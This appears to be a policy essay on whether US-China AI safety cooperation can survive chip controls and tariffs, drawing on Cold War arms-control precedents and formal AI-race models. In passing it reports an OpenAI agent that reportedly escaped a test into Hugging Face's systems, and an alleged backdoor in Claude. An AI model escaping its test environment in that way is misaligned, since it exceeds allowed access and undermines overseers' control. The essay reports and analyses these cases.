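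China shipped 512 tonnes of rare-earth magnets to the United States in August 2026, 13% less than a year earlier and 20% less than in July, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). China's magnet exports to the whole world reached a record in the first half of 2026 while Beijing held back supplies to the United States, according to Hsiao's *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (2026), so a general shortage does not easily explain the fall. China's exports of rare earths themselves to all countries fell 8.7% by weight in the first ten months of the year, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026).

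Washington lifted its restriction on H20 chips partly in exchange for magnets, but a year later the magnets were still arriving slowly. If American negotiators conclude that Beijing accepts concessions on chips but doesn't keep its side of the deal, they will be less willing to offer such concessions for anything else, including cooperation on AI safety.

### Whether "safety" is a name for containment

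Chinese officials have long accused Washington of using security as an excuse. In June 2026 the commerce ministry said the United States had abused export controls "under the pretext of national security", according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). This suspicion can easily extend to AI safety, especially because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

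Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that AI safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise (Thorbecke, 2026, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). Xi was more careful in a speech in Shanghai in July. He called for AI to stay under human control, but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others. He evidently wants safety measures, as long as Washington does not write them for its own benefit.

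China's fear that American safety proposals are meant to contain it is reasonable even if American officials are sincere. If both countries agreed to stop training models above a certain size while American companies were ahead, the agreement would help keep those companies ahead. If the two countries enforced it by controlling the supply of chips, the United States would have most of the means of enforcement. A sincere safety proposal could have the same text as a plan to contain China, and Beijing could not tell which it was by reading it.

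So far the AI dialogue gives little support to the containment argument. The September commitments restrict no Chinese company, and Bessent kept chip controls out of the New York session. Washington has also imposed its controls openly in the name of national security, without needing AI safety as a cover. The argument fits American policy on Chinese models better. Bessent has said that keeping American laboratories ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers are using in cyberattacks. Hackers may well be using them this way, but his remedy also favours American companies.

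Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, criticizes both governments. Washington says it wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has not published its own agenda, leaving the Americans to propose most of the topics. Beijing could ease the containment problem by proposing safety measures that it would accept itself.

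### Whether an American lead helps

Defenders of chip controls argue that the controls make safety easier. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that denying chips to authoritarian countries gives democracies a buffer, which they can use to build powerful AI more carefully. Without a lead, a company that stopped to fix a dangerous model would risk losing to a less careful rival. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls hold back, which gives Amodei a commercial interest in the policy but does not refute his argument.

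The argument depends on whether anyone uses the lead to improve safety, and the evidence is mixed. Xiao notes that in June 2026 the Trump administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security that encourage tests of advanced models. But Trump still opposes guardrails, and the chip rules don't require American companies to slow down or test more when they are ahead. Companies could just as easily use a lead to get further ahead as to be more cautious.

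Another version of the argument is that the lead gives Washington bargaining power. If China is short of computing power, it might accept safety commitments in return for chips, or it might want talks because it fears what American laboratories could build. The first possibility looks weak at present, because Washington has already allowed H200 sales without asking for anything on safety, and China has ordered few. Beijing might be more interested in the newest chips. The second is hard to test, since China's interest in talks could equally come from its fear of AI hacking.

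The two versions also conflict, because the United States has to keep its lead to gain time for safety, but has to be willing to give up some of it to use chips as a bargaining asset. Washington could sell older chips and keep the newest, which is roughly what it does now, but then it has less to offer. Thorbecke would keep chip access out of safety talks because the risks cross borders and both countries have their own reasons to reduce them.

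### Disputes over each other's models

In 2026 the dispute spread from chips to AI models. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Americans were shocked at how close Chinese models had come to their own. Many suspected distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction Chinese companies found to have stolen intellectual property this way. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao.

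By 20 November the administration had not carried out the threat but had acted on related complaints. On 19 October it sanctioned five Chinese companies and investment entities linked to Linwei Ding, whom a jury had convicted of stealing AI secrets from Google, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). The same day it published a late-July order banning the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI from federal civilian agencies, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

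China has its own complaints about American models. A national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using the model, Xiao writes. The commercial effect was probably small, because Anthropic had already barred Chinese-owned companies from its services in 2025. Whether the flaw was deliberate matters more, because software often contains accidental weaknesses that a suspicious government may mistake for deliberate ones.

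The Trump administration has also considered making American companies disclose on their websites when they use Chinese models, as Airbnb does with Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. Officials hoped to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). If so, the wish to keep relations calm was already softening American policy. Discouraging the use of Chinese models would be difficult anyway, since they were the three most used in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and even a US government website had used one of Alibaba's.

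### Less to share, more to discuss

These disputes give the two governments more to discuss in their AI dialogue. Xiao proposes a system for the governments to notify each other of AI vulnerabilities, which either could use to report an alleged backdoor privately before announcing it. He also mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. Banning each other's models could leave both countries with fewer tools in an emergency.

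Beijing seems to accept that it can argue with Washington over sanctions and still talk about AI. The day after the October sanctions, its commerce ministry issued a statement that condemned them and the federal ban but also urged Washington to "make good use" of the AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). This suggests that Beijing was not looking for an excuse to leave the dialogue.

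But the disputes also make candour riskier. In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than American ones, and Lutnick used the finding to warn against relying on foreign AI. A Chinese laboratory that shared a worrying test result today might supply evidence for a ban on its products. In the earlier example of trust, the narrow deal was worth making with only a 20% chance that the other side would honour it. If the possible loss grew to match the gain, because a company that shared a result could lose its foreign customers, that chance would have to be 50%.

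Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. Washington imposed some in October and November, and the leaders still met, so a summit evidently doesn't require this restraint. It may matter more in talks between specialists, who have to decide how much to reveal.

Chip controls probably do the most harm to verified limits on training, the most demanding form of cooperation. Inspectors would need to know where large numbers of chips are and who is using them, and American officials need the same information to enforce the controls. When Beijing's regulator questioned Nvidia about the H20, one of its concerns was tracking. A device that reports a chip's location could help both countries check an AI agreement, but Beijing has good reason to refuse the device as long as Washington uses such information to cut off Chinese customers.

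## Have rival states kept safety cooperation going during economic conflict before?

Rival governments have often kept safety arrangements going through economic disputes, while security disputes have done more visible damage. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their main nuclear agreements under Western trade controls much broader than today's chip rules. *Debate Around U.S. Foreign Trade Legislation as an Element of Détente* (Yungblyud and Ilyin, 2023) traces those controls to 1949, when Congress restricted exports of almost any kind to the Soviet bloc and Western governments set up a committee, COCOM, to coordinate their own restrictions. A technology embargo therefore doesn't rule out safety cooperation. But both sides had lived with this one for years before they began to negotiate, so the sudden economic ruptures of 1975 and 1980 are a closer match for the 2025 tariff war.

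### The trade agreement that collapsed in 1975

Henry Kissinger, who ran American policy towards Moscow under Richard Nixon and Gerald Ford, used trade as a reward for good behaviour. Yungblyud and Ilyin write that in May 1971, after a breakthrough in talks on nuclear missiles, he told the Soviet ambassador that Nixon had approved a delayed sale of vehicle-making equipment. A trade agreement in October 1972 promised the Soviet Union most-favoured-nation status, meaning the ordinary tariffs that applied to most American trading partners.

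Congress then added the Jackson-Vanik amendment, sponsored by Senator Henry Jackson and Representative Charles Vanik, which denied ordinary tariffs to communist countries that restricted emigration. Its main target was the Soviet Union's treatment of Jews who wanted to leave. In October 1974 Kissinger and Jackson exchanged letters on a compromise that would let the president waive the condition. Jackson's letter, which he released to the press, set a minimum standard of 60,000 visas a year. Papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Anticipated Questions and Answers at Presidential Signing of the Trade Bill* show that the Soviet assurances contained no such number. Another law capped American government credit for trade with the Soviet Union at $300 million over four years.

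Moscow rejected the arrangement in January 1975. Kissinger told Ford on 11 January that the Soviets had sent "a tough note" and considered themselves free of their 1972 obligations, which included repaying American wartime aid, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975). Kissinger announced the rejection on 14 January, according to JTA's *Jackson Reaffirms Justification for Linking U.S.-Soviet Trade with Russian Emigration Practices*. The same day, the White House's *Resumption of SALT Talks* (1975) confirmed that the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) would resume in Geneva on 31 January, as the two leaders had agreed in November.

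Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin had lunch with Kissinger and Vice President Nelson Rockefeller a day later. Dobrynin (1975), in *From the Journal of A.F. Dobrynin*, reported that both Americans endorsed a message from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, urging the two sides to press on with everything else despite the setback in trade. Kissinger also warned him to expect some public ambiguity about whether the trade dispute would spread, because he wanted Congress to worry that it would. Officials sometimes exaggerate the risk of a dispute spreading to influence people at home, so a public warning today that tariffs will harm AI cooperation might be a similar tactic.

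The arms talks survived partly because both leaderships blamed Congress. Brezhnev could still believe that Ford wanted good relations, though he had new reason to doubt that Ford could deliver them. Kissinger saw this danger even before the rejection, telling Ford on 6 January that the Soviets faced the "same dramatic haggle on SALT as they had on trade" (Office of the Historian, *Memorandum of Conversation*).

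The US and Soviet governments had planned to finish the SALT II treaty in 1975 but signed it only in June 1979. Disputes over cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber, the war in Angola and an American election probably explain more of the delay than trade does. Yungblyud and Ilyin give Jackson-Vanik more weight, treating it as essentially the end of "high détente", the warmest period of the Cold War. But their figures show only a mild economic break, since US-Soviet trade rose from $1.19 billion in 1973 to $2.3 billion in 1976, helped by older contracts and a grain agreement.

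The clearest damage was to emigration, the one subject Congress had tied to trade. About 35,000 Jews left the Soviet Union in 1973 and about 13,000 in 1975, although the decline had begun before Moscow rejected Congress's terms. This is a discouraging precedent for making AI safety part of a tariff deal.

### Rules for warships

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which set procedures for ships and aircraft operating near each other and banned simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The agreement left out encounters between submarines, at American insistence, according to *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Neither navy had to reveal how its weapons worked, and a captain could see at once whether the other side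 was obeying the rules.

Officers from the two navies met every year to go over complaints. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) reports that incidents fell substantially in the first decade. Relations were also better for much of that decade, so the rules may not be the only cause of the decline.

The agreement came under much more strain in the spring of 1980. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan, an American grain embargo was in force, and the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of six violations in about a week around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, writes that the Pentagon considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow that May. A legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement because it might let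 Moscow claim that Washington had breached the agreement and would have to renegotiate it. He also said the review was the proper place to complain about violations.

The Americans went to Moscow but declined the lavish outings of earlier reviews. Their hosts kept pointing out that it was not the Soviet Navy that had invaded Afghanistan. Reviews continued in this plainer style through 1983. That year, Navy Secretary John Lehman said Soviet crews had stopped several kinds of harassment after the Americans raised them. The US Navy had also changed how its aircraft approached Soviet bombers.

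The U.S. Naval Institute's *Revisit Incidents at Sea* mentions gaps of several years in the reviews of the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement. But the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) describes a meeting held 49 years after the signing, when the Soviet Union no longer existed.

Cifrino's argument applies well to AI. A government angry about a violation has a reason to attend a meeting held to hear complaints, but it can skip a general dialogue in protest. A fixed annual review by technical staff would probably make the AI incident channel more durable, but neither government's September 2026 text provides for one.

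### The grain embargo and SALT II

SALT II, the best-known safety agreement to fail during an economic conflict, failed because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, not because of the economic conflict. On 3 January 1980, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate on the treaty because the invasion had made the debate "inappropriate at this time" (White House, 1980). The invasion also led him to announce the grain embargo a day later and, in *Address by President Carter to the Nation*, to put off new consulates and most of the cultural and economic exchanges then under consideration.

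The treaty was already in trouble before the invasion. It needed 67 Senate votes, and on 17 December Carter (1979), in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, was still answering doubts about its terms and the military balance. The Byrd Center's *Senator Byrd and the SALT II Treaty* says the invasion "further eroded" its chances. Senate Democrats urged Carter to request the delay so that Republicans could not claim to have forced him to withdraw the treaty, according to a press report from that week in the CIA archives.

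Ronald Reagan lifted the embargo in April 1981, largely to help American farmers, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. If the embargo had been what blocked SALT II, lifting it should have improved the treaty's prospects. It did not, and the Senate never voted on the treaty. This is imperfect evidence that the embargo was not the obstacle, because Reagan disliked the treaty anyway.

The embargo didn't stop governments from talking about nuclear weapons either. American and Soviet negotiators held preliminary talks on missiles in Europe in October 1980, while it was still in force. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* reports that both governments also said they would observe the SALT II limits as long as the other did. In January 1980, *Statement by Ronald Reagan* urged Carter to abandon those limits until Soviet troops left Afghanistan, but as president Reagan kept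 to them until 1986. An unratified treaty that both sides could monitor by satellite therefore restrained them, at least loosely, for about six years.

Carter kept an existing written trade commitment even when he embargoed grain sales to the Soviet Union. The Miller Center's transcript of his speech shows that he blocked 17 million tons of grain "in excess of that amount which we are committed to sell". The Soviet Union still received the amount guaranteed by the 1975 grain agreement.

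### Sharing the idea of a lock

A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone without the code from arming a nuclear weapon. President John F. Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962 because he feared that a rogue officer, an ally or a thief might use one of the weapons. American officials had reason to want Soviet weapons locked as well, since an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

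In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Pentagon lawyer John McNaughton said in a public speech in Michigan that the United States was installing locks on its nuclear weapons, and explained what they were for. The government kept secret the circuits, the codes and how the lock fitted into the warhead, any of which might have helped somebody defeat the lock or copy the weapon. The Soviet Union later developed its own controls, though it is hard to say how much the American example influenced them.

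The United States and the Soviet Union had hardly any trade to disrupt at the time, and Western technology controls were strict. The disclosure succeeded because it required so little of either side. In the earlier formula for trust, the possible loss, L, was close to zero. Washington needed no promise in return and would have gained even if Moscow had despised the United States.

Sharing the devices themselves proved much harder than sharing the idea. In the 1990s Chinese weapons scientists asked for American help with such locks, and the Clinton administration refused, partly because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons, but Pakistani officials suspected that any American device inside a warhead might contain a hidden off switch. A Chinese regulator raised a similar fear about Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.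 Sharing a safety device takes more trust than sharing an idea, because the recipient has to believe that the device does nothing else.

### The suspensions over Taiwan

China has cut off safety channels with the United States when it objected to US actions on Taiwan. On 5 August 2022, two days after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi left the island, Beijing cancelled three kinds of military meeting and suspended five other areas of cooperation.

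| Channel | Beijing's action | Resumption |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | Suspended | Biden and Xi agreed to resume in November 2022 |
| Counternarcotics | Suspended | Agreed in November 2023; working group met in January 2024 |
| Defence policy talks | Cancelled | January 2024 |
| Maritime military safety meetings | Cancelled | April 2024 |
| Calls between theatre commanders | Cancelled | September 2024 |
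| Return of illegal migrants | Suspended | Deportation flights in 2024 |
| Legal assistance and work against cross-border crime | Suspended | Partial and less well documented |

The US-China maritime meetings, the closest counterpart to the US-Soviet naval reviews, took 20 months to resume, while the climate talks took about three months. So the channels that most resemble an AI incident line were among the slowest to recover. Another security dispute prolonged the gap. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, Beijing refused a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin.

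The Pentagon in 1980 and Beijing in 2022 faced similar choices and decided differently. American officials thought postponing a review would weaken rules they valued. Chinese strategists have long suspected that rules for safe encounters mainly make it safer for American ships and aircraft to patrol close to China. A government that believes a safety channel benefits the other side more can close it as punishment.

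Beijing took a narrower step in July 2024, when it suspended talks on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation over American arms sales to Taiwan. The two governments had held only one round, in November 2023, so Beijing gave up little by suspending them. Other military contacts kept recovering. In September 2024 China gave Washington some advance notice before firing an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. China was evidently still willing to give a short warning that helps prevent a dangerous mistake, even during a dispute that had stopped broader talks.

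### Whether security disputes do more damage than tariffs

On this record, security disputes have broken more safety channels than tariffs have. In November 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of talks on missiles in Europe when new American missiles began to arrive there. No comparable walkout followed the trade rupture of 1975, and the tariff war of April 2025 did not lead to suspensions like those of August 2022. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai to discuss maritime safety on 2 and 3 April 2025, just as Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, though the worst escalation came in the week after they finished.

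There are exceptions in both directions. In May 1972 Nixon mined North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were docked. Brezhnev still received him in Moscow two weeks later to sign the naval agreement and the first SALT accords, because Moscow wanted the agreements enough to overlook a serious provocation. According to the Office of the Historian's record, Kissinger later told Ford that the United States had bombed a Soviet ally "to smithereens and they did nothing".

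Economic measures have also disrupted military talks. In September 2018 Washington sanctioned a Chinese military procurement department and its head, Li Shangfu, for buying Russian jets and missiles. Beijing recalled its navy chief from a visit to the United States and postponed a meeting of senior officers. By June 2023 Li was defence minister, and he declined to meet the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, while the sanctions remained. Because these sanctions had a military target, they are more like chip export controls than tariffs on consumer goods.

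A simpler reason may explain much of the difference. A government can answer a tariff with a tariff, as China did in 2025, but it has no equivalent response to a visit to Taiwan. It therefore shows anger in other ways, and cancelling meetings does it little harm. If so, safety channels have been fairly safe from tariff disputes because China had better ways to retaliate. They would be in more danger if Beijing ran out of American goods to tax or decided that further tariffs hurt China too much.

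These cases support only a modest conclusion. Historians remember dramatic cancellations better than meetings that quietly never happened. The shocks also differed in severity, since invading a country is much graver than withdrawing ordinary tariff rates. Beijing also chooses which reasons to announce. It suspended arms control talks in July 2024, two months after Biden raised tariffs on Chinese electric cars, and officials angry about several things may have named only the one that mattered most to them.

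Still, the pattern is a reason to watch Taiwan at least as closely as tariffs. Releasing the arms package for Taiwan that the White House has been holding up could threaten the AI dialogue more than the proposed 20% tariff would.

### How far the Cold War resembles the AI rivalry

Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, regards making the most advanced AI models safe as today's equivalent of preventing accidental nuclear war, because both governments would suffer if the models behaved in ways their makers did not intend. The difficulty, in his view, is that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws to attack, also have military or intelligence value. Neither government is likely to give up those uses.

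But nuclear weapons also had military value, and the superpowers kept thousands of them while cooperating to prevent accidents. The naval agreement avoided a similar problem by leaving out submarines. An AI incident channel could likewise leave out intelligence agencies' deliberate actions and cover only accidents and criminals, but it would then miss some of the worst dangers, as the naval agreement did.

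The comparison is weaker on verification, because AI models are harder to count than weapons. SALT II limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, and satellites could photograph silos, submarines in port and airfields. A trained AI model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes and store almost anywhere. Data centres are easier to find, but a photograph of one does not show whether it is training a dangerous model or recommending videos. Collisions at sea also had witnesses on both sides, whereas the staff of one laboratory may be the only people who know about an AI accident.

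Who owns the technology also affects how easily states can cooperate on safety. American and Soviet leaders could order their own armed forces to install locks on warheads or keep their distance from the other side's ships. But the leading AI models are built by private companies, which sell them around the world and lose customers when they admit to failures. A government that promised to report AI incidents would first have to make its companies report to it. Safeguards on open models are harder still to guarantee, because users can remove them, which nobody could do to a lock inside a guarded warhead.

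The Cold War precedents therefore fit some forms of AI safety cooperation much better than others. Countries can publish the idea behind a safeguard or agree on a way to report accidents without having to count anything. The arms control treaties are a poor guide to limits on how large a model either country may train, because those limits depend on counting.

### Whether interdependence makes a rupture less likely

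The US and China also trade far more than the US and the Soviet Union did. Their goods trade reached a record $690 billion in 2022, more than 50 times US-Soviet trade in 1976, even after adjusting for inflation. Yungblyud and Ilyin argue that détente collapsed partly because its economic and technical foundation was too weak, which suggests that the US-China relationship should be sturdier. Xiao points to shared supply chains, researchers who move between countries and open-source software as evidence that the two countries' AI industries still depend on each other.

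Events since 2022 partly support this argument. The tariffs of April 2025 were so costly to both countries that negotiators cut them within about five weeks, and the rare-earth crisis that October ended in a truce within a month. Carter's grain embargo, by contrast, lasted almost 16 months. Economic ruptures may be shorter when both sides have a lot to lose, which leaves less time for them to damage anything else.

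Economic dependence also gives each government leverage over the other, as China's controls on rare earths have shown. It did not protect safety talks in August 2022, when Beijing suspended them but kept selling to the United States, even though trade between the two countries was heading for a record. Interdependence could even put the AI dialogue at greater risk, because a government that depends too heavily on trade to break it off may break off something that would hurt it less.

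## Does racing for AI leadership remove the reason to cooperate?

Racing for AI leadership doesn't remove the reason to cooperate, because a serious AI accident could hurt the leading country as badly as the one behind. But the race makes governments reluctant to accept safety measures that would slow them down. Their reluctance depends largely on how much they fear losing, and a trade conflict can add to that fear.

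### The security dilemma

Two governments can end up racing even if both only want to be safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains that many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, British leaders believed it was meant for use against them. AI creates the same problem because a model that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can fix them can also find flaws in Chinese software, and Beijing cannot be sure how Washington will use it.

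Jervis compares two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side would rather both held back, but fears being the only one to do so. The name comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. A hunter who runs after a rabbit gets a smaller meal and leaves the others with nothing.

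The tables below apply both games to an AI race, with invented payoffs. The American payoff comes first in each pair.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| US races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two tables differ only in the payoff for racing alone. It is 5 in the first, where the winner benefits from its victory, and 2 in the second, where the winner may lose control of the AI it has built.

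Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60% chance that Beijing will hold back, and a tariff dispute lowers this to 40%. In the prisoner's dilemma, Washington's expected payoff falls from 3.4 to 2.6 for racing and from 1.8 to 1.2 for holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so the loss of trust doesn't change Washington's choice. In the stag hunt, the payoff for holding back also falls from 1.8 to 1.2, but the payoff for racing falls only from 1.6 to 1.4, so Washington switches from holding back to racing. The break-even point is 50%, as in Kydd's model of trust, where benign governments have the stag hunt payoffs minus one point.

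Jervis says a prisoner's dilemma that the same states play repeatedly can be analysed much like a stag hunt, so trust matters there too. But he thinks the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. When Americans disputed whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the country would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters expected catastrophe if it did. Americans who disagree about racing China to advanced AI are similarly divided over how dangerous it would be for China to get ahead.

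*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, because governments care more about being ahead than being safe. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the rivalry between them. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure. But if ψ is 1 and both countries slow down equally, neither loses security by this measure. Even under this pessimistic formula, both countries could favor an agreement, though each would be tempted to break it.

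### How a race erodes safety

The best-known formal model of an AI race comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. It has five variables:

- n is the number of teams competing to build the first powerful AI.
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters. If it is low, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.
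- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is its capability, c, minus its level of safety precautions, s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 in a disaster, so e is how much a team loses when a rival succeeds instead.

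Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and both know it. The weaker team can overtake only by setting its safety at least 0.4 below the leader's. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, overtaking is worth about s − 0.4 to the weaker team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the enmity between the teams. These are equal when s = 0.4/e. If the leader chooses a higher safety level than that, the weaker team will lower its own safety enough to overtake. When e is 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. When e is 0.5, it is 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance. Halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster by two thirds, even though neither team's capability has changed.

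In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Armstrong and colleagues average over all possible leads to get the overall chance of disaster. When µ is at least as large as e and every team knows every other team's capability, it is

(µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ) − µ / (e(n + 1)) + 1

With two teams, and µ and e both equal to 1, the first term is zero and the second is 1/3, so the chance of disaster is 67%. Adding a third team raises it to 75%. The next table shows the results for two teams, with µ still at 1, under the paper's three assumptions about what teams know.

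| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, e = 1 | Chance of disaster, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

These percentages come from invented inputs and are not forecasts. In the model, lower enmity reduces the danger whatever the teams know, but the effect of information varies. The danger is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race. At moderate enmity, the danger is lower when teams also know their rivals' capabilities than when they know only their own. But when e is 1 and µ is 2, it is higher (42% against 33%), because a team that knows its rival is close behind has a strong reason to skimp on safety.

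### Luck, secrecy and fear of AI

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the outcome. Their variable "decisiveness" measures how reliably a small lead brings victory. By their formula, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when decisiveness is 1 and an 88% chance when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing a little safety is then more likely to change who wins. In their main example, where enmity is high, public knowledge of capabilities increases the danger only when decisiveness is above 6.

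Their historical cases also suggest that better information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and discovered that the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that race. But when the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik, the United States could see that it was slightly behind, and it sped up.

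If American and Chinese officials used their AI dialogue to compare capabilities, they might calm the race or intensify it, depending on how close the two countries turned out to be. Exchanging information about accidents and safeguards is less risky because it need not reveal who is ahead.

More recent models include the possibility that both governments fear AI itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to pause work on superintelligence or to race and accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they fear losing control enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it little, both race, especially when they are nearly level. In between, the choice can become a stag hunt, in which both states prefer a joint pause but each will race if it expects the other to, so diplomacy and trust decide the outcome. A smaller advantage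 from winning makes a pause easier. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, and the 15% is a rough figure based on expert surveys. But the conclusion that governments must fear AI before they will restrain it doesn't depend on the exact number.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result for two companies that can adjust their speed at any time. When the hazard is low, companies that start out even cannot sustain a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety research. Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as AI.

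### What a tariff dispute could change

A tariff dispute seems more likely to change enmity than any other variable in these models. Through tariffs of 145% and cuts in rare-earth supplies, each government has seen how the other behaves when it has an economic advantage. A Chinese official could reasonably expect Washington to use a lead in AI the same way, and so see an American victory as worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams, public capabilities and µ at 1, raising enmity (e) from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the chance of disaster from 42% to 48%. Nobody has measured e for the United States and China, and it can't be calculated from the polls showing that more Chinese people saw the United States as a threat in late 2025.

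Hostility also depends on what each government thinks the other wants AI for. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, warn that if Beijing thought American AI threatened Communist Party rule, it might cut corners on safety, build giant data centres faster than the United States could, or even go to war. They recommend reassuring Beijing that Washington doesn't intend to undermine its authority. They wrote at the height of the tariff war, in April 2025, and expected the tariff war to make negotiations difficult. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, argues that treating every AI advance as one side's loss makes safety cooperation politically difficult just when it is most needed.

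Tariffs probably have less effect on the value of winning, which depends mainly on what advanced AI could do for a country's economy and armed forces. But leaders' statements can raise it. In July 2026, Trump said, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period," according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026).

If winning the AI race is valuable enough, a state can gain by breaking an agreement even when cheating is easy to spot. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of keeping an agreement at 1 and compares it with the value of breaking it. Suppose winning is worth 2, losing is worth nothing, and a race has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the other side notices the violation at once, the cheater has about a 50% chance of winning, so cheating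 is worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8, and the state does better to keep the agreement. If slow detection raises the cheater's chance of winning to 80%, cheating is worth 1.28, and the state does better to cheat. But if winning is worth 3, cheating is worth 1.2 even with immediate detection.

Tariffs have even less effect on what each country knows about the other's AI. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so American researchers can download and test them regardless of tariffs. Both countries would probably keep unreleased models and military projects secret even without a trade conflict.

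### The case for winning first

Supporters of a race argue that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, so the United States must not come second. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, trace this view to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and to Amodei of Anthropic, who wants a coalition of democracies to achieve "robust military superiority". On this view, Washington should build a lead and then bargain from strength.

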